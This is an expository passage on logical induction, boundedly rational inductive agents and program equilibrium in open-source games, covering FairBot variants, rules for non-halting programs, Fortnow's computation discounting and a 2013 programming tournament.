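A logical inductor can be confident that a proof search fails without having a short failure certificate. Let φₖ be the sentence "FairBot(k) finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates". Each φₖ is easy to write down, and PA can prove it by checking the whole search. For large k, a logical inductor over PA therefore gives φₖ a probability near 1 on day k, whether or not a proof of φₖ fits within k symbols. For any computable function f, it does the same for the statement that PA has no proof of a contradiction within f(k) symbols. This also holds for consistent systems stronger than PA, such as PA+1, for which Pudlák expects PA to have no certificates of polynomial length. FairBot(k) couldn't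 use these probabilities because it accepts only proofs, but an agent with a different rule could.

### Which programs halt

Suppose a program can efficiently write down a list of other programs. The programs on the list may take any amount of time to run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove three results about a logical inductor over PA:

| Programs on the list | Sentence priced on day n | Price tends to |
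|---|---|---|
| All halt | "Program n halts" | 1 |
| None halts, and PA proves this for each one | "Program n halts" | 0 |
| None halts, whether or not PA can prove it | "Program n halts within f(n) steps", for any computable f | 0 |

All three follow from the theorem about lists of provable sentences, because PA can prove that a program halts if it halts, and can refute "program n halts within f(n) steps" if program n never halts. The proofs may be enormous, but the theorem only requires the sentences to be easy to produce.

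These results don't contradict the halting theorem, because each applies only to a list of programs that all halt or all run forever. If a list mixes the two kinds with no pattern that an efficient trader could detect, the price of "program n halts" is not guaranteed to be near the truth on day n.

If a single program runs forever but PA can't prove that it does, the price of "the program halts" also approaches a limit strictly between 0 and 1. The search for a contradiction in PA is an example. If the price sank towards 0 instead, a trader could spend 50 cents on a share when it fell below a half, 25 cents on another when it fell below a quarter, and so on. The trader would own ever more shares for a total of a dollar. Since PA never refutes the sentence, some labelling always makes all those shares pay, so the trader would exploit the market.

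We might want a reasoner to become certain that a program never halts as it watches the program pass every finite number of steps. Garrabrant and colleagues cite a proof by Sawin and Demski that no computable process of revision can approach beliefs that have this property, satisfy a weak form of consistency, and avoid certainty about unsettled sentences. This limitation matters little to an agent with a deadline, because it needs to know whether a program will halt in time, which is the subject of the third result.

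### A sentence about its own price

AntiBot, the contrary program that searches for proofs about itself, is no trouble for a logical inductor. For every k, "AntiBot(k) defects" is a theorem, so its price on day k tends to 1. To make trouble for the inductor, a sentence has to refer to the inductor's own prices. By the diagonal lemma, there is for each day n a sentence χₙ such that

⊢ χₙ ↔ Pₙ(χₙ) < ½.

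The sentence is true if its own price on day n is below 50 cents, and false otherwise. At a price of 30 cents, it is true, and a buyer gains 70 cents. At 70 cents, it is false, and a seller keeps the 70 cents. If a trader bought at every price below 50 cents and sold at every other price, the market maker could never find a price at which that trader would not trade. The definition of a trader requires continuity to rule out such traders.

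A continuous trader might buy one share at 49 cents or less, sell one at 51 cents or more, and change its order gradually in between, doing nothing at exactly 50 cents. It then buys only when the price is below 50 cents and the share will pay, and sells only when the price is above 50 cents and the share is worthless. Anyone can confirm this later by recomputing the price on day n. If the price were below 49 or above 51 cents on infinitely many days, the trader would repeatedly gain about half a dollar per share. It can limit its risk by holding only a dollar's worth of unconfirmed trades at a time, so it would exploit the market. The same argument works with any margin in place of one cent, so Pₙ(χₙ) tends to one half.

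Each χₙ is still either true or false, since the price on day n is a definite number. After that day, the price of χₙ moves to 0 or 1 as the deductive process catches up. On the day itself, though, the price is so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can profit from guessing which side it is on. With a threshold of 80% in place of one half, the price tends to 80 cents, and the proportion of true sentences so far keeps returning to about 80%. (Reflective oracles handle similar questions by giving a random answer.)

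Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a person whose friend has a precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely it is that, at ten o'clock tomorrow, the person will assign this very claim a probability below 80%. Becoming confident in the claim would make it false, which is a reason to doubt it, but doubting it would make it true. The person ends up so close to 80% that they can't tell what the scanner will show.

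A logical inductor's beliefs about its own prices are similarly slightly imprecise. When asked on day n whether that day's price of φₙ lies between two given numbers, it becomes almost certain of the right answer as n grows, unless the price is within a small margin of either number. This margin shrinks towards zero as n grows.

### Trust in one's own later reasoning

An agent that relies on proofs has trouble trusting its own future self. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, study agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which may in turn approve others. Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving in PA that the action is safe, and has to decide whether to hand over to a successor with the same rule. It can't go through the successor's proofs now, because the successor will deal with situations that haven't come up yet. It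 needs the general principle that whatever the successor proves to be safe is safe, which means proving

□p → p

for every statement p of the form "this action is safe". By Löb's theorem, PA proves □p → p only if it already proves p. The agent can therefore vouch for the successor's conclusions only where it could have reached them itself. A stronger system can vouch for proofs in PA, but then each successor has to use a weaker system than its predecessor.

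Logical inductors have a form of self-trust that avoids this problem. Roughly stated, it is

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p,

where the bar means "given that". If a logical inductor supposes that it will later consider φ more than 95% likely, it considers φ at least about 95% likely under that supposition, even if φ seems improbable to it now. Its current price for φ is also approximately the price it expects to set later, so it doesn't expect to change its mind in any particular direction. Like the other theorems, these concern efficiently generated lists of sentences as n grows.

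The exact theorem has to allow for sentences like χₙ. Let φ be "the inductor's price for this sentence on that later day will be below one half". If that price is one half or more, φ is false, so the inductor would be wrong to trust the price and should instead give φ a probability near 0. The theorem therefore replaces the sharp condition "the later price is above p" with one that takes effect gradually around p. Conditional on the later price being exactly one half, the inductor gives φ a very low probability. Conditional only on the later price being extremely close to one half, it gives φ a probability of about one half.

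An agent can trust its successor's beliefs without approving its decisions, which also depend on the successor's goals and how it chooses. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't block agents who reason with probabilities, but note that he gave no positive result. They sketch conditions under which expected-utility maximisers would preserve their own properties, for several versions of updateless decision theory.

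### Choosing by testing promises

An obvious way to turn a logical inductor into an agent is to have it take the action with the highest expected payoff at current prices. This requires the probability of each payoff given each action. If the agent rarely takes some action, bets about its payoff are rarely settled, so a mistaken price can persist, much as spurious proofs mislead agents in the five-and-ten problem. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, credit Garrabrant with pointing out that the approach fails for reasons of this kind. Trying actions at random would help, but they don't think rationality should require it.

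Their own theory does without probabilities. An agent faces a sequence of decisions. In each round, it picks an option, states an estimate of its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also has a collection of hypotheses, each of which may recommend an option in every round and promise a certain reward for it. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, if it meets two conditions:

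- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent has to test it by doing what it recommends. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

An agent can meet both conditions by holding an auction among the hypotheses in each round. The highest bidder chooses the agent's action, pays the amount it promised, and receives the reward. A hypothesis can't bid more than it has, so one that promises too much runs out of money. Each hypothesis gets a small allowance that adds up to an infinite amount over time, so it can try again after any number of failures. The total allowance given out per round shrinks towards zero, which keeps the agent's average overestimate from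 staying above zero.

An agent must choose between a sure reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π. Under standard Bayesian theory, the agent's only guidance is to calculate the digit. A BRIA that faces a long series of such choices learns to value the unpredictable digit at 0.5, so it takes the 0.6.

The method also works against an opponent that predicts the agent's choice. In what Oesterheld and colleagues call the Simplified Adversarial Offer, option A pays one half, and option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A and 0 if it chooses B. An agent that knew all the consequences of its own program would know that the option it rejects is always better than the one it takes, so it could never choose the better one. A BRIA considers only the rewards it receives. The hypothesis "choose A and expect one half" predicts the reward correctly whenever the agent follows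 it, so the agent can reject it only a finite number of times. The agent's estimates must therefore be at least one half from some round on, and its average reward must also be at least one half in the long run. Since B pays nothing whenever the agent takes it, the agent chooses A in nearly every round.

A BRIA needs slightly more time than its hypotheses. If each hypothesis runs within a time limit g(t) in round t, up to a constant factor, some BRIA runs within g(t) times a factor that grows as slowly as one likes. But no BRIA runs within the hypotheses' own limit, provided there are infinitely many rounds in which the agent has a real choice and its estimate is below 1. Otherwise, one of the hypotheses could be a contrary program that runs the agent, recommends an option the agent doesn't take, and promises a reward of 1. The agent would reject this hypothesis forever without testing it,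 which the second condition forbids.

### Two such agents in a game

When two BRIAs play the same game against each other round after round, each has to learn from a partner that is also learning. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that in the long run each player averages at least what it could guarantee with a single fixed action. They also prove that for any pattern of play that gives both players more than this, there are two BRIAs whose long-run behaviour comes as close to it as one likes.

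In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can guarantee a reward of 1 by defecting, and mutual cooperation gives each player 2, so two BRIAs can learn to cooperate almost all the time. Each cares only about the current round, so the usual explanation, that players fear later punishment, does not apply. They can cooperate because a BRIA judges a hypothesis such as "defect and expect 2.5" only by the rounds in which it tests that hypothesis. If the other player also defects in those rounds, defecting yields 1 and the hypothesis loses credibility. By contrast, learning rules that minimise regret, the difference between the rewards a player got and those another choice would have brought, always end in mutual defection.

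The theorem shows what can happen, but worse outcomes are possible too. Two BRIAs could also cooperate in one round out of a hundred and defect in the rest, since their average payoff would be slightly more than 1. The guarantee is even weaker in matching pennies, where no fixed action guarantees anything. A BRIA could lose 99 rounds out of 100 to another BRIA, although it would win half of them by tossing a coin.

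### Probabilities for one's own options

BRIAs estimate the reward an option will bring, but they never assign a probability to choosing it. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi think deliberation should work this way. They hold that an agent who is still deciding has no use for probabilities of its own options, a view known as "deliberation crowds out prediction".

One of their arguments concerns betting. Suppose someone offers a commuter a bet that pays $100 if she walks to work today, for a small stake. She can accept, walk, and collect the money. Her willingness to bet depends on the prize and on how much she minds walking, so we can't infer from it how likely she thought she was to walk. If a probability is supposed to show in the odds at which a person will bet, her options have none. The other argument is that such probabilities would be useless to her, because she chooses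 by comparing what would result from walking and driving, and knowing how likely she is to choose either doesn't help.

Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* suggests that both arguments are weaker than they look. Levi, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, replies that Rabinowicz has misstated the thesis. According to Levi, he and Spohn claim only that probabilities for one's options play no useful part in deliberation, not that such probabilities are contradictory without further assumptions. Alan Hájek's *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) answers a wider range of arguments for the thesis and proposes several theoretical uses for these probabilities. Hájek's charge, as Vavova summarises it in a reply, is that the thesis conflicts with mainstream epistemology and decision theory and has absurd consequences.

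Logical induction supports Levi's decision not to rest the case on contradiction. Suppose an agent always takes whichever of two actions its own logical inductor assigns the lower probability. The inductor still assigns the agent's decision a consistent probability, close to one half. But that probability doesn't help the agent decide, which is closer to Levi and Spohn's point than to Hájek's.

These probabilities still matter to an agent that chooses by the probability of each payoff given each option. Such an agent must be uncertain which option it will choose, even if it never uses the probabilities it assigns to its own choices.

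*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers a weaker claim, that nobody can always predict a free agent's choice, even with full information about the agent and even if it doesn't choose at random. Contrary programs confirm this, but only because they receive the prediction before they act.

### The guarantees on any given day

The theorems about logical inductors describe their behavior as the number of days goes to infinity, but an agent with a deadline has to act on a particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor remains one even if every price on day 23 is set to 0, and the same is true of any change to a finite number of days. The criterion therefore gives an agent whose deadline is day 23 no guarantee about that day's prices.

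No algorithm can calculate, for every sentence, how long an agent must wait for the price to get close to its limit. Suppose an algorithm could compute, for any sentence, a day from which the price stays within a quarter of its limit. Let p be a program that computes this day for the sentence "p outputs 0", looks up the sentence's price on that day, and outputs 1 if the price is above one half and 0 otherwise. If p outputs 0, the sentence is a theorem and its limiting price is 1, so the price on that day was above one half and p should have output 1. If p outputs 1, the sentence can be disproved and its limiting price is 0, so the price was below one half and p should have output 0. Both cases are contradictory, so no such algorithm exists. The limiting prices are therefore only limit-computable, meaning that computed guesses approach them but no algorithm can determine, for every sentence,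 when the guesses are close enough.

The algorithm is also far too slow to use, because it tries lists of prices one by one while simulating a growing number of traders. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no usable estimate of how much computation a task will take. A designer can make the inductor faster by restricting the traders to, say, n² steps instead of any polynomial number, but it will then miss more patterns.

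The objection is decisive against using a logical inductor in a real agent, but it does much less to weaken the theorems as proofs of what is possible. They show that a single computable method can predict its own beliefs, handle sentences like χₙ and trust its later judgement. Löb's theorem rules out the corresponding trust for an agent that relies on proofs in one system.

BRIAs need much less computation relative to the hypotheses they consider, but their guarantees also hold only in the long run. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could determine how best to spend ten hours of computing time on an arbitrary problem, or at what odds to bet on Goldbach's conjecture. They instead require an agent to learn from a long series of decisions. A player who submits a program to a one-shot game has no such series to learn from, unless the program has first learned from similar games.

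## Players whose programs may never halt

Logical inductors and BRIAs are designed never to halt, so they keep setting prices or making choices indefinitely. But a player in a one-shot program game needs a program that halts, because the game ends only when every program has output an action. A program that "never halts" may therefore be one that keeps making decisions forever or one that never reaches a decision.

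### Acting forever

A repeated game suits a program that acts forever. In each round, the program reads the moves so far and outputs its next one. The program never halts, but it must finish computing its move in each round. If it never outputs a move in round seven, it has failed in the same way as a program that never outputs a move in a one-shot game.

Nobody can confirm or rule out, just by watching, that a program will produce an output in every round. A program that has acted in a thousand rounds may get stuck in the next, and one that has produced nothing since round seven may still act later. This is harder than the one-shot case, where anyone who waits long enough will see a program halt if it ever does.

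If every program acts in every round, the standard theory of infinitely repeated games applies. In *Program equilibrium—a program reasoning approach*, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013) recall its folk theorem, which states that players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than the others could limit that player to. They do this with trigger strategies, which punish anyone who stops cooperating.

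For example, suppose a player of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates until the opponent defects, and from then on always defects. Each round counts β times as much as the one before, where β is between 0 and 1. An opponent who always cooperates averages 2. An opponent who always defects gets 3 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a weighted average of 3(1 − β) + β = 3 − 2β. Always defecting therefore does no better than always cooperating if β is at least one half.

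### Two programs that simulate each other

CopyBot runs its opponent on CopyBot's own text and then takes the same action the opponent took. It cooperates with CooperateBot, defects against DefectBot, and never cooperates with a deterministic opponent that defects against it. But when two CopyBots play each other, the simulations never end and neither chooses an action. The payoff table of the Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't cover this case, so the game needs an extra rule.

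The rule also affects players who want to trap an opponent in a loop. A deterministic opponent that halts cannot trap CopyBot, because CopyBot only repeats the opponent's own computation. A program that tests its opponent in other situations is easier to trap. CautiousBot, for example, first runs its opponent against DefectBot and defects if the opponent cooperates there. Otherwise, it does the same as CopyBot. CautiousBot resembles PrudentBot but uses simulation, and it never cooperates with a deterministic program that defects against it.

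An honest program can defect against DefectBot and cooperate with everyone else, which earns 2 against CautiousBot. TrapBot instead loops forever when it reads DefectBot's text and defects against everyone else. When TrapBot plays CautiousBot, it defects at once, but CautiousBot never finishes its first test, which runs TrapBot on DefectBot's text. Whether TrapBot earns more than the honest program depends on the rule for programs that never halt.

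**Admitting only programs that halt.** Tennenholtz's language has no loops, so every program in it halts. For other languages, he requires each program to reach an action whatever the other programs are. CopyBot, CautiousBot and TrapBot do not meet this requirement. He also suggests a large penalty for anyone who submits an invalid program and a large reward for the other players.

Duclaux and colleagues apply the requirement to a set of programs instead. A set is mutually halting if each program in it halts against every program in it, including a copy of itself. There may be more than one such set. For example, suppose one version of CopyBot cooperates with exact copies of itself and simulates everyone else, and a second version differs only in a comment. Each halts against CooperateBot, DefectBot and its own copy. But the two versions run forever against each other, so a mutually halting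 set can contain only one of them.

In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) leave the payoffs undefined when programs don't halt. When they check for an equilibrium, they consider a switch to another program only if all the programs would still halt with probability one. A player could therefore switch to TrapBot against CooperateBot but not against CautiousBot, so the programs a player may submit depend on what the opponent submits.

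Suppose a referee stops any program still running after T steps and enters a default action for it. If the default is to defect, two CopyBots get 1 each. If the default is to cooperate, they get 2 each, but a player can get 3 against CopyBot with a program that waits until just before the limit and then defects. CopyBot has to run this program before it can copy it, so it misses the deadline and the referee enters "cooperate" for it.

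A program can also include its own timer. Two CopyBots with equal timers both run out of time and take the default action in their code, as does the agent that simulates itself for m steps.

*Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow 2008) allows any program and multiplies each player's payoff by 1 − δ for every step that player's program takes. A player whose program never halts gets 0. If the opponent's program halts, the opponent gets the best payoff its action could have brought, reduced only for its own computing time. Two CopyBots therefore get 0 each. TrapBot gets almost 3, because 3 is the best payoff for defecting.

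Fortnow chose this rule to avoid punishing a player for the time that the other player's program takes. He notes that his results also hold if the player who halts gets the worst payoff for its action instead of the best. TrapBot would then get almost 1. The results also hold if both players' computing time reduces both payoffs, in which case TrapBot would get 0.

**Treating the program differently for each player.** Alex Mennen's *prisoners dilemma with visible source code* (2013) announced a tournament on the online forum LessWrong that used a third approach. A program that doesn't return C or D is treated as cooperating when its own player is scored and as defecting when the other player is scored. Two CopyBots therefore get 0 each, the payoff for cooperating with a defector. TrapBot gets 1 and CautiousBot gets 0.

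| Rule | Two CopyBots | CautiousBot and TrapBot |
|---|---|---|
| Only programs that always halt | not admitted | not admitted |
| Time limit, default defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Time limit, default cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Fortnow's main rule | 0, 0 | 0, almost 3 |
| Fortnow's rule with shared discounting | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Tournament rule | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

Two CopyBots are not in equilibrium under any of these rules. If a rule gives them 0 or 1 each, either player could switch to CooperateBot, which the other player's CopyBot would copy, and get 2 or very nearly 2. If a rule gives them 2 each, either player could do better by switching to the slow defector.

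The honest program scores 2 against CautiousBot, so trapping scores higher only under Fortnow's main rule or a time limit that defaults to cooperation.

A rule that discourages traps can still encourage threats. With shared discounting, a player whose opponent never halts gets 0, which is worse than the 1 it can always get in the ordinary game by defecting. Suppose player 2 submits a program that cooperates only with a program called Bully and defects against all others. Bully defects against that program and loops forever against any other. Ignoring the small discount for the steps they take, Bully's player gets 3 and player 2 gets 0. The two programs are in equilibrium. If player 2 switched programs, Bully would loop and player 2 would still get 0. If Bully's player switched, player 2's program would defect, and Bully's player would get at most 1.

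The tournament rule avoids both problems because facing a program that never halts is exactly as good as facing a defector. Looping hurts the opponent no more than defecting would, and a player who traps the opponent in a loop gains no more than if the opponent had defected. A player who loops also gets one unit less than it would have by defecting.

### What a referee can check

Several of these rules depend on whether a program ever halts, and no referee can apply such a rule correctly in every case. For any Turing machine M, we can write a program that ignores its opponent, runs M, and defects if M halts. If this program plays DefectBot, then under Fortnow's main rule DefectBot's player should get a payoff of almost 1 if M halts and almost 3 if it doesn't. A referee who could always assign the right payoff, or even one within half a unit of it, could solve the halting problem.

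The tournament rule has the same problem if "doesn't return C or D" means "never returns C or D". The player who submitted the program above should get 1 if M halts and 0 if it doesn't. A referee can assign payoffs once both programs have stopped, but while one is still running, the referee may be unable to tell whether to keep waiting.

Admission rules only move the problem to an earlier stage, because no referee can recognise every program that always halts. A referee can limit entry to programs written in a restricted language or programs that come with a proof that they halt, but either rule shuts out some programs that would have halted. In the discussion of the tournament's results, someone suggested a language in which every program halts. Another participant objected that programs could then no longer simulate arbitrary opponents. This is true because an interpreter for such a language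 can't be written in the language itself.

A time limit is easy to apply because a referee only has to run each program for T steps. In the tournament, Mennen set the limit at ten seconds and treated any slower program as having failed to return an action, even if it would eventually have halted.

Discounting also works without a deadline if both players' computing time reduces both payoffs. After t steps, no player in the Prisoner's Dilemma can get more than 3(1 − δ)ᵗ. The referee can stop when this maximum is negligible and assign payoffs of 0. Fortnow suggests a δ of about 10⁻¹² for computers of the time. The largest possible payoff then falls below 0.01 after about 5.7 trillion steps, which take about six seconds on a machine that performs a trillion steps per second.

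Under Fortnow's main rule, this works only for the player whose program is still running. The other player's payoff stopped shrinking when their program finished, but its size still depends on whether the opponent's program will halt, so a referee can't always determine it. Fortnow and Santhanam still prefer to discount each player's payoff only for that player's own running time, because a player who has finished can use the remaining time for other things.

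Van der Hoek and colleagues avoid the problem of programs that never halt by not running the programs against each other. Their strategies are finite decision trees with conditions such as "if he cooperates". An outcome is coherent if every decision in it meets the conditions in the strategies. If two players each cooperate exactly when the other does, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both coherent, so the strategies alone don't determine what happens. In matching pennies, if one player's strategy is to show the same side as their opponent and the opponent's is to show the opposite side, no outcome is coherent. (Reflective oracles resolve cases like this by randomising.) Van der Hoek and colleagues give a condition under which exactly one coherent outcome exists, and prove that checking whether any exists is NP-complete in general.

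### The 2013 tournament

Mennen's tournament had 21 entries, and each played one round against every other. Entrants wrote their programs in Scheme, a language that makes it easy to run text as a program. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* reports that the three highest-scoring programs ignored their opponents' code and chose at random. Margaret Sy's winning program scored 39 points and defected more often than it cooperated.

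Several programs simulated their opponents and used a timer to stop and defect if the simulation took too long. A participant called Quinn wrote a program to exploit simulators that had no timer. It cooperated with CooperateBots, and against everyone else it waited nine seconds and then defected. An opponent that ran it twice would exceed the ten-second limit, and one entry timed out this way.

Under the tournament rule, Quinn's player got 1 point from such an opponent, the same as from one that defected, but the opponent got 0 instead of 1, which Quinn said was the purpose of the delay. Lowering an opponent's payoff is pointless in the Prisoner's Dilemma itself, where players care only about their own payoff, but it helps in a contest that ranks them. So a rule that removes the incentive to trap opponents in a single game may not remove it in a tournament.

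Because so many programs chose at random, the official scores depended heavily on luck. One participant ran the tournament another 100 times. Quinn's program, which had scored 33 in the official run, had the highest average, 37.08, and Sy's averaged 34.95. This doesn't show that stalling works, because an entry by a participant called selbram, which had defected against everyone in the official run, came second with 36.15. The stalling program may have done well mainly because it, too, nearly always defected, and many opponents cooperated with it anyway.

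Selbram meant the program to copy its opponent after an extra check, but it always defected. Selbram had expected the tournament to include many similar programs it could cooperate with. Programs that cooperate by simulation need partners that respond to them, and this tournament had few.

*49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026) describes a later tournament for short JavaScript programs that disqualified programs for running too long. In a contest, disqualification would make traps more attractive than Mennen's rule did, because a program that stalls but stays within the limit could get a rival that simulates it disqualified. Filan recalls that simple tests of the opponent's text were better than nothing for players who couldn't do much computation.

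### When computing time reduces the payoff

Fortnow's discounting settles what happens to programs that run forever, and it also gives players who can use loops and simulations a wide range of equilibria. In his construction, each player chooses a random string of bits and submits a program that contains it. If the two programs are the same apart from these strings, they combine the strings bit by bit and look up the result in a table, which gives both players' actions. If the opponent's program has any other form, the player's program simulates it and takes the action that gives the opponent the lowest payoff.

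In matching pennies, for example, each string can be a single bit. The programs show the same side if the bits are equal and different sides if they aren't, so each player wins half the time. Neither player can change these odds by choosing their own bit differently, because the other player's bit is random.

A player who submits a different program does worse. If that program halts, the opponent's program simulates it and shows the side that beats it. If it tries to simulate the opponent's program in return, as the contrary program E does, neither program halts and both players get 0. The threat of this endless loop sustains the equilibrium. When both players follow the equilibrium, their programs finish quickly.

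This punishment is harsher than Tennenholtz's. In his equilibria, the action players use to punish a deviator may be random but doesn't depend on the deviator's action, so in matching pennies the deviator still wins half the time. Fortnow's programs wait for the deviator's action before choosing their own, so the deviator never wins.

The construction also works in some games that have no Nash equilibrium, such as the Largest Integer game. Each player names a whole number. The player with the larger number wins 100, and if the numbers are equal, each player wins 50. This game has no Nash equilibrium because whatever one player does, the other can name a number that is almost certainly larger. Under Fortnow's rule, two programs of the required form can both name 1. If a program of this form faces an opponent of any other form, it simulates the opponent and names a number one higher. A player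 who deviates therefore gets 0, either because their program never halts or because the opponent's number is larger.

Fortnow and Santhanam show that discounting gives this game an equilibrium, though a wasteful one, even if the players can't read each other's code. Both players spend so long computing and writing down huge numbers that their payoffs shrink to almost nothing, and they hardly care who wins.

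Discounting also explains why a player might choose not to look for the best move. Fortnow considers chess with payoffs of 100 for a win, 50 for a draw and 1 for a loss. Perfect play is the only Nash equilibrium in the usual theory. But if finding the perfect move means searching the whole game tree, it takes so long that the discounted payoff is less than the player would get by resigning at once. Fortnow argues, without proving it, that the right equilibrium would resemble how people and computers play, searching part of the tree and estimating the value of the positions they reach.

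The method depends on having no negative payoffs. Subtracting 2 from every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma does not change how anyone should play in ordinary game theory, but it does under Fortnow's rule. Two DefectBots would then get almost −1 each, and either player could get 0 by switching to a program that never halts. Fortnow and Santhanam therefore restrict themselves to positive payoffs. Negative payoffs encourage players to put off acting, and it is hard to define what happens if one player acts and the other never does.

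Halpern and Pass showed that even when payoffs are positive, a tiny penalty for computation can remove an equilibrium. Matching pennies loses its equilibrium if each coin toss carries a small penalty. The same happens under discounting, without source code, if a program takes an extra step to toss a coin. That step reduces the player's payoff by only a share δ, about one part in a trillion, but in an exact equilibrium no player can gain anything by switching.

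In Fortnow's program game, the players choose their random bits before the programs start, so randomising takes no computing time. Fortnow and Santhanam let the programs toss coins while they run, but use a different notion of equilibrium, called uniform equilibrium, that allows for computers getting faster. They prove that every Nash equilibrium of a finite game has a corresponding uniform equilibrium. The problem that Halpern and Pass found is therefore serious for the exact definition of equilibrium, but need not make much practical difference when computation reduces the players' payoffs very little.

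### Cooperating outright with a small probability

A small change to CopyBot makes two copies halt and cooperate without a referee, a proof or a comparison of texts. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed the ε-grounded FairBot, which cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent's program against its own and copies the opponent's move. Someone had already posted code for a program of this kind, under the name MimicBot, in the discussion before Mennen's tournament.

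When two copies meet, the first may start a simulation of the second, which may start a simulation of the first, and so on. At each level, the chain ends with probability ε. The probability that it goes beyond n levels is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows, so the programs halt with probability 1, even though an endless chain is conceivable. The program at the last level cooperates and each program above it copies the one it simulates, so both players cooperate and get 2.

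The expected number of levels is 1/ε. If ε is one per cent, the chain has 100 levels on average, made up of the original program and 99 simulations. Half of all chains end within 69 levels, and only about one in 23,000 goes beyond 1,000.

These numbers count levels, not computing time. If each level runs at full speed, the time grows in proportion to the depth. But if each program interprets the next step by step, so that every level runs at half the speed of the one above, a chain of n levels takes about 2ⁿ times as long as one level. Each level has a 99% chance of being followed by another, so the expected running time is then infinite, even though the programs halt almost surely. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* also mentions long running times as a weakness of this program.

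The two copies form a program equilibrium if ε is at most one half. Suppose a player switches to a program that cooperates with probability p. The ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, because the simulated run has the same chance of cooperating as the real one. A player gets 2 if the opponent cooperates, plus 1 for defecting, so the player who switched gets

2(ε + (1 − ε)p) + (1 − p) = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

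If ε is below one half, this is highest at p = 1, where it equals 2. If ε is one per cent, a program that always defects gets only 1.02.

The repeated game also required β to be at least one half. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round, and the probability 1 − ε of going one level deeper corresponds to β. Players can thus get the benefits of a repeated game while playing only once.

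Unlike CliqueBot, the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with versions of itself that contain different comments or use a different ε. It also cooperates with CopyBot, since only one of the two has to end the chain of simulations, and with a FairBot(k) that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability one, if k is large enough. A short proof that the ε-grounded FairBot always cooperates with FairBot(k) would make FairBot(k) cooperate. The ε-grounded FairBot would then always cooperate too, either outright or by copying FairBot(k), so bounded Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists.

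Cooper and colleagues point out that simulation can also work where proof is hopeless, for example when the opponent is a large neural network that nobody knows how to analyse. But the program loses a little against defectors. With ε at one per cent, it cooperates with DefectBot once in a hundred games on average, and its average payoff is 0.99 instead of 1. A smaller ε reduces this loss but makes the chains longer.

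The ε-grounded FairBot has another weakness when payoffs are discounted. Suppose each level takes a million steps and δ is 10⁻¹². With ε at one per cent, two copies playing each other use about 100 million steps on average, which reduces the payoff from 2 to about 1.9998. CooperateBot gets almost exactly 2 against the ε-grounded FairBot, because CooperateBot acts at once and FairBot copies it. The two copies are therefore no longer in exact equilibrium, since either player would gain slightly by switching to CooperateBot. If one did, the other would gain much more by switching to DefectBot.

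Fortnow's programs don't have this problem, because they punish every program of a different form, even one that differs only by saving time. This makes the equilibrium exact, but the programs lack the tolerance of different code that makes Oesterheld's program attractive. When computing costs are small, an approximate equilibrium may be preferable, since neither player could gain more than about 0.0002 by switching.

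### More than two players

Oesterheld's program doesn't extend directly to three players. Suppose each program acts outright with probability ε and otherwise simulates both of the others. Each run then starts 2(1 − ε) new ones on average, or 1.98 if ε is one per cent. Let q be the probability that such a process ever ends. Either the program acts outright, or both simulations have to end, so

q = ε + (1 − ε)q².

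For ε below one half, the relevant solution is q = ε/(1 − ε), which is about 1% here, so the programs run forever with a probability of about 99%. The same happens in a two-player game if the opponent runs the ε-grounded FairBot twice before it acts.

Simulating one randomly chosen opponent would end the process, but it can leave the program without the information it needs. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives everyone 3, or defect, which gives 8 to the defector alone. Player 1 can take 3 from one of them and give it to the other. To discourage defection, player 1 has to punish whoever defected first. But if player 1 simulates player 2 and sees a defection, player 2 may have defected only to punish player 3.

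Cooper and colleagues prevent endless simulation by having each program set a limit in advance on how deep the simulations may go. The program reads a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many come before the first one below ε. If this count, T, is zero, the program acts at once. Otherwise, it simulates all the programs, including itself, at each of T earlier time steps. It gives them the same sequence with some numbers removed from the front, so their counts are lower and no chain of simulations can be deeper than T. The simulations produce a history of what everyone did at each step, as in a repeated game, which the program can use to identify who defected first.

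In the three-player game, players 2 and 3 can cooperate until someone defects and then defect, while player 1 punishes the first defector. If player 2 or 3 defects first, that player gains 5. If the others notice, the defector loses 3 because the other stops cooperating and 3 more because player 1 punishes the defection. The others notice with probability at least 1 − ε, so the expected loss is at least 6(1 − ε). Defecting therefore brings no expected net gain if 5 ≤ 6(1 − ε), that is, if ε is at most one sixth.

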